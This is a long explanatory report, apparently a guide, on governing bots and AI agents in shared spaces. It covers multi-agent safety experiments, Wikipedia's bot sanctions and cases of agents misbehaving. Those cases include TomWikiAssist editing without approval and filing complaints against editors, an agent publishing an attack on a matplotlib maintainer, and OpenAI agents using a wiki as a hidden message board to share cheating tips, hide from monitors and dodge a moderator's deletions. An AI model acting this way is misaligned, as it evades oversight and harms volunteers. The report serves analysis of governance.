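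The problem with group orders was mostly timing. In at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order met the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block. Letting only a designated lead place the order barely helped, raising the figure to 47 per cent.

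Adding a lead did help with the computing budget. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when the lead had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent when the researchers told agents not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The single agent scored 84 per cent, but it might also have improved with the same instructions.

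These results don't mean that everyone should share one agent. Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that people's requests would compete, and the single agent could read all of them. Real users may not want to reveal their finances or medical problems to an agent that also works for other people. They would also have to agree on who operates it and how it should choose between their requests, which the researchers settled in advance by assigning a value to each outcome.

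### Who checks the whole result?

Agents can also let a problem through when they all have the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

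The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how the agents chose between safety and cost.

Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower, on average, when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. When the agents instead had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A group can't assume that a model's teams will be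 as careful on one job as on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the safety gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each coder on a team had one part of the program to write, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher for safety than teams, but 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

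This is good evidence that responsibility mattered, though not proof. Another Claude model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts, and knowing each run's result beforehand could have influenced its judgement, even though it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The most useful remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, and by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety document for the team. The document alone added 15 points. Group chat and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, so the safety lead probably helped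 because only one coder had the job. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Wikipedia names a responsible person for each bot, but no one has the job of checking how all the bots work together. Instead, Wikipedia relies on people like RussBot's developer, who fixed a problem that an administrator had caused. A group with several AI agents could assign this job to a member, who would check the agents' combined result and have the power to pause any of them.

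### How far Wikipedia's experience applies

Wikipedia's low rate of conflict between bots probably owes much to the kind of work they do. A redirect needs only one repair, so it makes no difference which bot gets there first, but if one person's agent uses up a shared computing budget, nobody else can use it. The 0.5 per cent estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will clash over money or appointments. The experiments don't provide a better figure for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately set up the competition.

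The conflicts on Wikipedia were also easy to diagnose because the bots had narrow tasks. CyberBot II made the same mistake on every affected page, and anyone who compared a few versions could see the loop. Two AI agents, by contrast, might rewrite each other's paragraphs in new words each time. The article would then never return to an exact earlier version, so the method that both groups of Wikipedia researchers used would find no reverts. Edit summaries would also be less helpful, since an agent can write a different explanation for every change.

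Wikipedia's public record is worth copying, and the clinic experiment gives some support for this. All the agents in that experiment could read and add to shared patient notes. For four of the five models, teams whose agents could not message one another did at least as well as teams whose agents could. But when agents shared a computing budget, teams without messages reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. A good shared record may sometimes be more useful than another chat channel, which agents can ignore or read too late.

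Conversations between operators may be the hardest part to copy. RussBot's developer knew whom to contact about Cydebot, but people who connect agents to a shared calendar or code repository may not know that other agents are there or who runs them. A group could require each agent to display its operator's name and a short description of its instructions. If two agents keep undoing each other's work, both should stop and contact their operators, since neither agent has the authority to decide which person should get their way.

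## How is a misbehaving bot stopped, and what happens to its operator?

The simplest way to stop a faulty bot is for its operator to switch it off, as CyberBot II's developer did after several editors complained. Editors also need ways to stop a bot whose operator is asleep, doesn't reply or thinks the bot is right. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy gave them several.

| Measure | Who can take it | When it works | How to reverse it |
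|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the operator | Anyone | When the operator reads it and acts | The operator changes the bot back |
| Stop button or control page, if the bot has one | Usually any editor | When the bot next checks it | An editor switches the bot on again |
| Report to the administrators' noticeboard | Anyone, but they must tell the operator | When an administrator responds | The reporter withdraws it |
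| Block | Any administrator | At once | An administrator lifts it |
| Re-examination of the approval | Anyone can ask for one | After a public discussion | The operator appeals or applies again |

An editor with a complaint doesn't have to try all of these in order. For a small fault, the policy recommends staying calm and messaging the operator. If the bot is causing a significant problem, editors should try the stop button and then talk to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, they can ask for a block straight away. Editors can also use re-examination when a bot works perfectly but they no longer want the task done.

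A control page is a wiki page that the bot reads as it works, and the bot stops if someone changes a setting on it. The page can also let editors turn off one task and leave the rest running. But a vandal could use the page to turn off an anti-vandalism bot, so administrators may limit who can edit it. Wikipedia only suggests that operators provide such a page, whereas Guild Wars Wiki requires a way for any user to pause a bot within five edits. A control page also relies on the bot's own code to stop the bot, and that code may be what has gone wrong.

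Wikipedia's software rejects edits from a blocked bot, so a block works even if the bot's code is broken. An administrator can block a bot for unapproved activity, for editing while logged out, or for editing from the wrong account. The block can cover the whole site or only some pages, and it can last for a set time or indefinitely, until an administrator lifts it. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish anyone.

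If someone seems to be running an unapproved bot from a personal account, administrators should use an indefinite "soft" block, which stops that account but not others on the same internet connection. A broader block might leave the operator unable to answer questions or repair the damage.

These measures don't undo the edits a bot has already made. Other editors can revert them, but the policy makes the operator responsible for repairs. It discourages reverting harmless changes to a page's code that readers can't see, because each revert would be another invisible change for volunteers to check. Under the policy, editors should report such changes to the operator instead.

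### Why the operator answers for the bot

Wikipedia's bot policy treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator, and every rule for ordinary accounts applies to it. If an approved bot damages 2,000 articles, its operator can't blame the program. The operator remains responsible even if other editors can change the bot's settings through a control page.

Holding the operator responsible is practical as well as moral. A block can stop a program but cannot correct it, and the person who wrote a bad instruction could run it again from another account. The operator can explain what the bot was meant to do, change the code and decide whether to keep running it. They can also arrange for someone else to answer promptly and civilly, as the policy requires.

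Wikipedia's bot dictionary, *Bots/Dictionary*, distinguishes the operator from the coder, who writes and maintains the program. They are often the same person, but when they are not, the operator is still responsible for the bot's edits, including any errors caused by bugs in the coder's program.

Neglecting a bot that has administrator powers counts as misuse of an administrator's tools, and the operator can lose those tools as a result. The bot then normally loses its powers too.

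### Editing like a bot

An operator could try to get around a block by making the same edits from a personal account. However, the policy applies its rule on disruptive bot-like editing whether a bot makes the edits, a person makes them with a script, or a person types every change. The rule covers fast or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain mistakes an attentive person would not make. A person editing this way must stop or may be blocked. Editing quickly does not by itself break the rule.

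Under the rule, volunteers don't have to prove how someone made an edit, which they usually can't see. The damage to an article is the same whether a person or a bot caused it. Wikipedia's bot dictionary calls a person who edits like a bot a "meatbot" and notes that meatbots have no bot flag. Their edits therefore fill the list of recent changes, so 1,000 harmless edits by a person can be more of a nuisance than 1,000 by an approved bot.

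Because the rule doesn't depend on the technology, some editors argued in 2026 that it already covered AI agents, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

### Complaints the Bot Approvals Group can't settle

The Bot Approvals Group has authority over tasks but not over operators, so it can withdraw its approval of a task but can't stop the operator from doing the task by hand, being rude to people who complain, or reopening the same argument every week. Its members may act as neutral mediators, but an operator can ignore their advice.

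Complaints about conduct go to ordinary dispute resolution, which can end in a ban. Wikipedia's banning policy defines a ban as a formal prohibition on editing some or all pages, or on making certain kinds of edits. The Arbitration Committee can impose one, and so can the community by consensus.

A ban on automated editing is harder to enforce than a block. There is no way to turn off a person's ability to use a script, so other editors have to look for signs of automation in their edits. This problem recurred in the cases of Betacommand, Rich Farmbrough and Magioladitis, three heavy users of automation.

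In 2009 the committee also ruled on a dispute over whether dates in articles should be links. Many people were mass editing, so withdrawing approval from one bot would not have ended the dispute. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2009), the committee halted mass removal of the links until the community approved a process for it, and required bots to follow the Bot Approvals Group's terms. It imposed measures on 21 editors, ranging from admonitions to site bans.

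### Betacommand

Betacommand ran BetacommandBot, which tagged images that did not meet Wikipedia's rules on using copyrighted material without permission. The task had a legitimate purpose, but both the bot and Betacommand's replies to complaints were controversial. According to a proposed decision from the 2008 case, copied on the mirror site Knowledge (XXG), several of the bot's tasks went beyond its approvals, and Betacommand had only recently separated the image tagging from the bot's other work. The policy did not require this separation, but making it earlier would have let editors deal with the disputed task without interfering with the others.

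The committee had criticised Betacommand's use of automated tools in an earlier case. In 2008 it told Betacommand to remain civil and run the bot within policy, as The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008) records. By July 2009 Betacommand was under a ban, which the committee lifted on strict conditions, according to seresin's *The Report on Lengthy Litigation* (2009).

The community also restricted Betacommand's editing. One limit was four edits a minute over any ten-minute period, a fifth of the customary maximum for a bot. In its 2012 decision, the committee found that Betacommand often exceeded this limit, worked without the community's approval, and saved edits without checking them for problems.

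By then editors were also arguing about what the restrictions meant. The committee voted 10 to 6 to replace them with a ban from the whole site for at least a year, as Lord Roem and Zhang (2012) report in *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*. A complete ban is harsher than a speed limit, but it is much easier to tell whether a known account has broken it.

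A person who uses a new account is harder to keep out. In a 2017 appeal, recorded in the Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, Betacommand admitted using two other accounts since the 2012 case. One of them, Werieth, had been active in 2013 and 2014. Andy Dingley, an editor, had recognised the account as Betacommand's and refused to treat Werieth as an honest contributor, so an administrator blocked Dingley. After administrators finally blocked Werieth, they took some time to unblock Dingley.

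In the appeal, Betacommand offered to avoid enforcing the image rules and to give up automated edits for a time. Supporters thought the risk was small because so many people would be watching. Opponents replied that the appeal focused on incivility and extra accounts and hardly mentioned years of careless automated editing. Nyttend, an editor, objected to any conditional return, arguing that the restrictions would lead to more disputes about whether Betacommand had broken them.

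Nyttend's objection fits what had happened before. The milder measures gave Betacommand several chances to keep doing useful work, but each time other editors had to keep checking it. The total ban reduced the checking but did not end it, and Dingley suffered the consequences of a deception that the ban was supposed to prevent.

### Rich Farmbrough

Rich Farmbrough, who had proposed the general opt-out tag, also ran bots. His main one, Helpful Pixie Bot, tidied articles, dated maintenance tags and checked book ISBNs. Neotarf (2013) reports in *The Farmbrough amendment request* that the Bot Approvals Group had approved all his bots' tasks, though its practices in 2007 were looser for obvious extensions of a task. Farmbrough tested new tasks carefully, in one case checking and saving more than 3,000 edits by hand over six or seven weeks.

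The trouble grew after September 2010, when Farmbrough changed the bot's general clean-up and other editors objected. He told Neotarf that he had agreed to reverse the changes and had rewritten the bot, but that complaints kept coming. One observer blamed the errors, which were a comparatively small share of a huge number of edits but took the people who maintained the articles an enormous amount of time to fix. Even a fairly accurate bot can cause this problem. If it makes 10,000 edits a day and one in 200 is wrong, other people have 50 new mistakes to find every day.

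In May 2012 the Arbitration Committee removed Farmbrough's administrator status and barred him from "any automation whatsoever". Its summary, *Arbitration/Index/Cases/2012*, adds that editors would assume any of his edits that reasonably appeared automated were automated. Lord Roem (2012), in *R&I review closed, Rich Farmbrough near closure*, reports that only two arbitrators still supported a full site ban. One of them, Kirill Lokshin, thought nothing less could be enforced because Farmbrough had used automation without disclosing it. Another arbitrator called a full ban "too draconian".

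Within days an editor asked the committee to narrow the restriction, calling it "overly broad and vague", according to The Signpost (2012). A later amendment required Farmbrough to make only completely manual edits by typing in the editing window, but people could still disagree about what counted as typing.

On 25 March 2013 someone accused Farmbrough of breaking the ban. Less than 13 hours later, an administrator blocked him for a year. Only the administrator and the accuser had taken part in the discussion by then. The administrator counted search and replace as automation because it has the effect of many keystrokes. Farmbrough replied that the caps-lock key would meet the same definition. He had asked the committee to reconsider the restriction, but it declined because he was now blocked.

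The evidence against Farmbrough was stronger than his joke about caps lock suggests. An editor, Guy Macon, examined one edit that removed quotation marks around italic words. It removed every opening mark but left some closing marks where no italic formatting followed. A person deleting marks by hand would normally remove both, so Macon concluded that Farmbrough had replaced them in batches. Farmbrough blamed a manual error.

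The enforcement was still too quick for a one-year penalty. A few disputed edits by a person are less urgent than a bot that may damage hundreds of pages while people discuss it. The committee could have stopped further editing while it waited for Farmbrough's reply. But Jclemens, a former arbitrator, argued that Farmbrough had repeatedly broken the restriction and could have had it lifted long before by typing his edits.

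T. Canens, a sitting arbitrator, defended the breadth of the ban on the grounds that Farmbrough made too many automated edits for a ban on only the bad ones to be practical. This is a good reason to restrict volume, but a limit on similar edits per day would have caught mass editing without an argument about search and replace. It would also have let a careful operator show improvement, although the speed limit on Betacommand suggests that numerical limits can fail too.

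The sanctions also left some work undone. None of Farmbrough's bots was running when Neotarf wrote in 2013. AnomieBOT had taken over some of the dating of maintenance tags. Its operator said it took on this job because Farmbrough couldn't keep his own bot unblocked. Nobody else was doing the general fixes.

Some editors feared that the case would discourage people from running bots. One commenter claimed to know several people who feared that a mistake would get them banned. Another, Nick-D, doubted this because Farmbrough had received so many chances. Neither gave figures, but a group that depends on volunteers has reason to distinguish clearly between making a mistake and refusing to stop.

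### Magioladitis and Yobot

Magioladitis, an administrator and former member of the Bot Approvals Group, ran Yobot, the bot that had drawn a complaint about Greek letters in 2011. Administrators blocked Yobot 19 times, about once every five months, between March 2009 and January 2017, when the Arbitration Committee took up the first case, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2017). They must have lifted nearly all the blocks to keep imposing new ones.

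The complaint was that Magioladitis refused to follow the policy on cosmetic edits, which alter a page's code without changing anything readers see. According to *From March* (GamerPro64, 2017), the committee barred Magioladitis from making most such edits with semi-automated tools and from unblocking Yobot after another administrator had blocked it. If someone stopped Yobot, Magioladitis was not to continue the same edits from a personal account.

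The committee also encouraged the Bot Approvals Group to define each task clearly enough to resist "scope creep". It asked the developers of AutoWikiBrowser, the editing program Magioladitis used, to consider technical ways of preventing bad edits. It could not require this because it has no direct authority over volunteers who develop open-source tools.

About three months later, a new dispute tested these measures. Editors had agreed that bots could replace an old kind of link to book numbers with a template, a reusable piece of page code. Two bots already had approval to do this. Magioladitis wanted Yobot to do it too, along with a package of minor fixes, but the Bot Approvals Group had not yet decided whether to allow it.

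On 21 June 2017, Magioladitis began making the changes from a personal account, apparently using Yobot's unapproved code. The Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2* (2017) records the first objection less than two hours later. Magioladitis stopped on 24 June, a few minutes after a second editor complained, but started again on 30 June. Magioladitis said that the two approved bots missed some links, that this was a chance to make other fixes, and that one editor's objection wasn't enough reason to stop.

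The earlier decision had warned only against copying Yobot's edits after someone "stopped or blocked" the bot. This task was awaiting approval, so Magioladitis had arguably followed the warning's wording, but the committee found that the editor had disregarded its spirit. That argument was weaker under the general rule on bot-like editing. The arbitrators also said that when others raise concerns about a series of similar edits, the editor must stop and discuss them, however quickly or slowly the edits were made.

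The community acted before the arbitrators did. In June it barred Magioladitis from most discussion of changing the cosmetic-edit policy, after a string of similar proposals in just over a week. In July it banned Magioladitis from using semi-automated tools on their main account for two months. An administrator then blocked Magioladitis for two days for breaking the discussion ban. But the community had no power at the time to remove administrator status, as BU Rob13, the editor who filed the second case, pointed out.

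Magioladitis told the committee that the edits were positive and the dispute had not affected readers. Magioladitis also said that BU Rob13 had "wanted blood" since the first case and had pursued other bot operators too. BU Rob13 replied that the community had agreed each time it discussed revoking a bot's approval. The arbitrators were deciding whether someone who kept making small fixes after objections should remain an administrator, not whether the fixes were useful.

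On 4 September 2017 the committee voted 12 to none to remove Magioladitis's administrator status. It also indefinitely banned Magioladitis from making purely cosmetic edits unless a bot's approval specifically allowed them, and from using AutoWikiBrowser or similar tools outside approved bot tasks. Yobot could therefore keep running its approved tasks. The committee sensibly treated the bot and its operator differently, limiting what Magioladitis could do alone but keeping work that other people had reviewed.

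In January 2020 the committee voted 9 to 0 to lift the ban on AutoWikiBrowser, with a year's probation during which any uninvolved administrator could restore the ban. The ban on cosmetic edits remained. The committee evidently thought the risk had fallen, which makes this the most successful of the three outcomes. The dispute was over edits that most readers would never have noticed, and reaching this outcome took two arbitration cases, two community bans and many blocks.

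### The cost of stopping a useful bot

When an approved bot stops, its work goes undone unless someone else does it. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), an earlier study by Geiger and Halfaker, measured this effect for ClueBot NG, which went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. They used these outages as natural experiments, comparing how editors and other programs dealt with bad edits when the bot was running and when it wasn't.

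Edits took almost twice as long to revert when ClueBot NG was down. A significantly smaller share was reverted during these outages, but people and other tools eventually reverted the edits that were missed. They could therefore replace the bot, but much more slowly, so more readers would have seen the vandalism in the meantime.

Nobody randomized the timing of the outages, so something else could have affected editing in the same weeks. Because there were four outages, a single unusual event is less likely to explain the result. But a study of reverts can't count vandalism that nobody found, and volunteers who cope for two weeks might not keep it up for a year. ClueBot NG later removed more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, so a day without it would leave people at least 1,300 more to deal with.

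Pausing most bots does far less harm. If Addbot had stopped for a week, some redundant links would have stayed in articles a little longer. An administrator should therefore be quicker to block a bot that tidies code than one that removes vandalism, unless the anti-vandalism bot is doing serious damage. A control page that turns off only the faulty task would be better than a block. Operators also need to know when a bot has stopped by accident, and Wikipedia's Bot Activity Monitor can alert them when a bot has not edited recently.

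### Is it fair for one administrator to stop a bot?

One administrator can block a bot before anyone has discussed it, even if a committee approved the bot and other editors may want it. The administrator may misunderstand the task or dislike the operator, but waiting for agreement would be worse if the bot is causing damage. At the customary maximum speed, a bot could make about 200,000 edits during a week-long discussion.

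A mistaken block is usually easy to correct. The operator can explain the task, another administrator can lift the block, and the bot can resume where it left off. If ClueBot NG were wrongly blocked for an hour, volunteers would have roughly 55 more acts of vandalism to remove, which is a manageable nuisance.

The review has to be independent, though. In the Farmbrough case, the Arbitration Committee reminded an administrator, Elen of the Roads, that a party to a case should not block another party or that party's bot. The opposite problem arises when an operator who is an administrator unblocks their own bot. The arbitrators later withdrew one of their findings against Farmbrough, but *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 9* records that they did not endorse his unblocking of his own accounts. Magioladitis was explicitly banned from doing so.

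Yobot's 19 blocks also show that a dispute can drag on when blocks are easy to reverse. Each block could stop a batch of edits, but none settled whether Magioladitis should be making them. After two or three blocks for the same reason, re-examining the task or the operator's conduct would make more sense than waiting for the next block.

Stopping a bot is even quicker on Discord, where a server's owner can remove it or take away its permissions without giving a reason. The bot may keep running on other servers, and the owner has no authority over its developer. If the owner is wrong, members have nobody independent to appeal to. A more serious problem is that removing a bot's permissions does not bring back the channels or messages it deleted. Hwang and colleagues found that strangers had used leaked bot tokens to wreck servers. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so a bot that is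 blocked late does less lasting harm there.

A group whose bot can delete things permanently should limit the bot's powers before installing it and make it easy to stop. Any trusted member could be allowed to pause the bot, provided they tell the operator why. Someone other than that member or the operator could then decide whether to restart it. The group can wait for the operator's reply before deciding on a penalty, because the bot is already off.

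## What happens when an AI agent never asks permission?

Wikipedia's ways of stopping a bot work best when its operator has applied for approval, reads messages and wants to keep their account. In March 2026, editors had to deal with an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which wrote articles for several days before anyone on the site knew that a program was running the account.

### TomWikiAssist

According to The Wikipedian, the account began editing in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It changed some articles and created several others, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style of a language model and flagged the problem on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and the program OpenClaw, and it added a notice to its user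 page. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked it indefinitely for running an unapproved bot.

Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes the agent's claim that it had been editing "for weeks", and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* repeats the claim as fact, but the Wikipedian's dates allow for about a week at most. The agent also said it was editing "at scale", but its output was a handful of articles, compared with rambot's 30,000.

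The block did not depend on the quality of the edits. The Wikipedian considered the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it disliked the slow approval process. Approval can take weeks, but a request to write articles without supervision would probably have failed anyway under the rule on context-sensitive changes.

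Before the block, an editor had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked on the account's talk page what the agent was for. Blocked accounts can usually still write there, and the next day the agent answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. Public code records suggested that the operator had changed the agent's program in between. The string isn't much use as a way to stop an agent if the operator can quietly disable it, and any vandal could also use it against a helpful agent.

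The agent then posted a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It said that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also said that posting the string was harassment and that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private person. The block kept it from the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing one there. An administrator responded by removing the agent's access to the talk page. On 12 March, a post on the agent's blog, *The Interrogation* (2026), called the block "Fair" but objected to the questions about who ran the account. The post didn't mention the conduct complaint.

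An agent can produce a complaint like this in seconds, while volunteers may need an hour to look into it, so a community has good reason not to give agents the same access to its complaints process as people. The privacy point was more serious because it concerned a real person. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators have to give only their Wikipedia account, which can be under a pseudonym. According to the blog, one editor asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which is more than the policy requires. But the editors were right to ask who was responsible, and the operator could have answered from an ordinary Wikipedia account.

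The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. *The Interrogation* states that Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and nobody reviewed the edits before they went live. Jacobs similarly told reporters that "important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the angry blog posts are poor evidence of an agent acting on its own initiative. Wikipedia holds the operator responsible either way.

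Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes an interview in which he said that the editors seemed "quite disoriented and terrified" and were burying their heads in the sand about new tools. The editors did spend far more time discussing the agent than its articles. But it was up to them to decide whether Wikipedia needed those articles and whether a program should write them, and Jacobs could have asked them first.

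In the next case, on 19 March, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind that was making generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, relays that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It stopped editing without arguing, and an administrator blocked it. Nobody named an operator, so editors could not tell whether the same person had opened another account.

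### The rule of 20 March

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline on large language models (LLMs), under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". An earlier guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate articles from other language editions, subject to further guidelines.

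The rule came roughly two weeks after TomWikiAssist was blocked, so it can't have been the reason for the block. The agent's new articles had already broken the earlier guideline. Gizmodo nevertheless explains the shutdown partly by noting that the agent qualified for neither of the rule's exceptions, and Malwarebytes dates the rule to March 2025, a year too early.

According to Beutler Ink, TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the rule either. Editors had been discussing what to do about AI agents since mid-February. But agents in general were part of the argument. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person using a language model (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

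Beutler Ink and *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, from International Business Times UK, both report a vote of 40 to 2. Adair reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. These accounts are compatible, and Wikipedia decisions are supposed to depend more on the arguments than on the vote count.

As of October 2026, an AI agent working on English Wikipedia therefore had to be disclosed and approved like any other bot, and even with approval it could not generate the text of articles. It could still do clerical work or bring things to editors' attention. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales would not let AI edit directly but suggested that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Such an agent could add its finds to a queue like AnomieBOT's and leave the writing to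 volunteers.

On 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia also switched on a warning for people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot into its visual editor. This should alert people who don't know the rule, but an agent can submit text without pasting anything and so never trigger the warning.

### Persuasion experiments on Reddit

The people affected by a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit found it unacceptable, even though a person had approved every post. On the forum r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used several accounts to post more than 1,000 comments written by language models. Some comments claimed a false identity, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a model first guessed the member's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument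 to them.

The researchers said they had read each comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless. By that account, the system was closer to assisted editing than to a bot. It still broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and members objected that they had confided in what they thought was another person.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the study. The university later said the committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but that this advice was not binding. A university can allow its own staff to run a study, but it has no authority to consent for a forum, and the forum's moderators never gave permission. They learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards, and they told members in April 2025.

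The researchers argued that the risk of AI persuasion was important enough to study and that telling people about the test would have spoiled it. The problem with telling people was real, but the researchers had alternatives. OpenAI had tested its models on posts copied from the same forum without showing the replies to the forum's members. The researchers could also have asked the moderators to recruit people willing to join debates that might include an AI.

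Banning the accounts could do little, because the researchers already had their data. The moderators had more success complaining to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. This pressure worked because the people responsible could be identified, and had employers and a paper they wanted to publish.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

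In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source Python library for drawing charts. Anyone may propose changes, but volunteer maintainers decide which ones to accept. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the agent's change because the project required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution. Maintainers had also set aside the task for newcomers who wanted to learn.

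The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name, accusing him of prejudice and speculating about his motives. Malwarebytes notes that the agent later posted an apology.

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. If that is true, the operator had authorised the agent to contribute code and run a blog, but had put no check on how it combined the two. The maintainers had authorised neither, but they could refuse the code and keep the account out of their project. Their review worked as intended, since nothing entered matplotlib without approval. However, they had no power to remove the post because it was on another site.

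This makes the case more worrying than TomWikiAssist's complaints, even though the case involved only one proposed change. A volunteer who expects a public attack for rejecting a change may approve it instead, or stop reviewing. Maintainers already receive abuse from people, but an agent can research and write a personal attack with almost no effort from its operator. The project could at least let several maintainers sign such rejections together, so that no single person becomes the target.

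### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that AI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a private message board for roughly two months in 2026. The agents, which were doing web research tasks for OpenAI, left one another answers, along with tips for cheating and for hiding their activity from human monitors.

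Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described OpenAI agents communicating through public wikis in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so on 19 June agents began making backup copies that the moderator would reach last, and one posted a notice telling the others where to look. The activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

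Even at its peak, the activity averaged fewer than two edits a minute, far below English Wikipedia's customary limit for a bot. The 13,000 edits would be only about 1 per cent of that site's weekly total, but on a wiki that hardly anyone used, they were more than a moderator could clear by hand.

The published totals differ partly because they count different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 agent edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the researchers' figures as roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so the traffic was better evidence. It included requests from an OpenAI web-fetching service and visits from internet addresses associated with the company.

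OpenAI at first said it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't reviewed, and disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It later confirmed the incident and called it misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It also said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases and that it was working on a reporting framework. Unnamed sources told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

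The researchers think OpenAI employees found the activity in June and shut it down, because it stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. If so, someone there knew more than two months before the public did. The visits make this plausible, but the agents' tasks might also have ended that week, and the burst in July suggests that any shutdown was incomplete. OpenAI has not said what it knew or when.

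These agents did not have permission to turn DseWiki into a message board, even though OpenAI had authorised them to use the web and the wiki let anyone edit. A wiki is open so that people can contribute to its subject. Moderators made it clear that the agents' pages were unwelcome by deleting them, but the agents treated the deletions as an obstacle to get around.

Besides DseWiki, agents edited a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). That is about one edit every three days, too slow for any speed limit to have revealed them.

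### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The reports led the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites. On 5 October 2026, its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, announced that the Foundation had found activity by agents it "believes" OpenAI ran (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). The Foundation also published a list of the edits.

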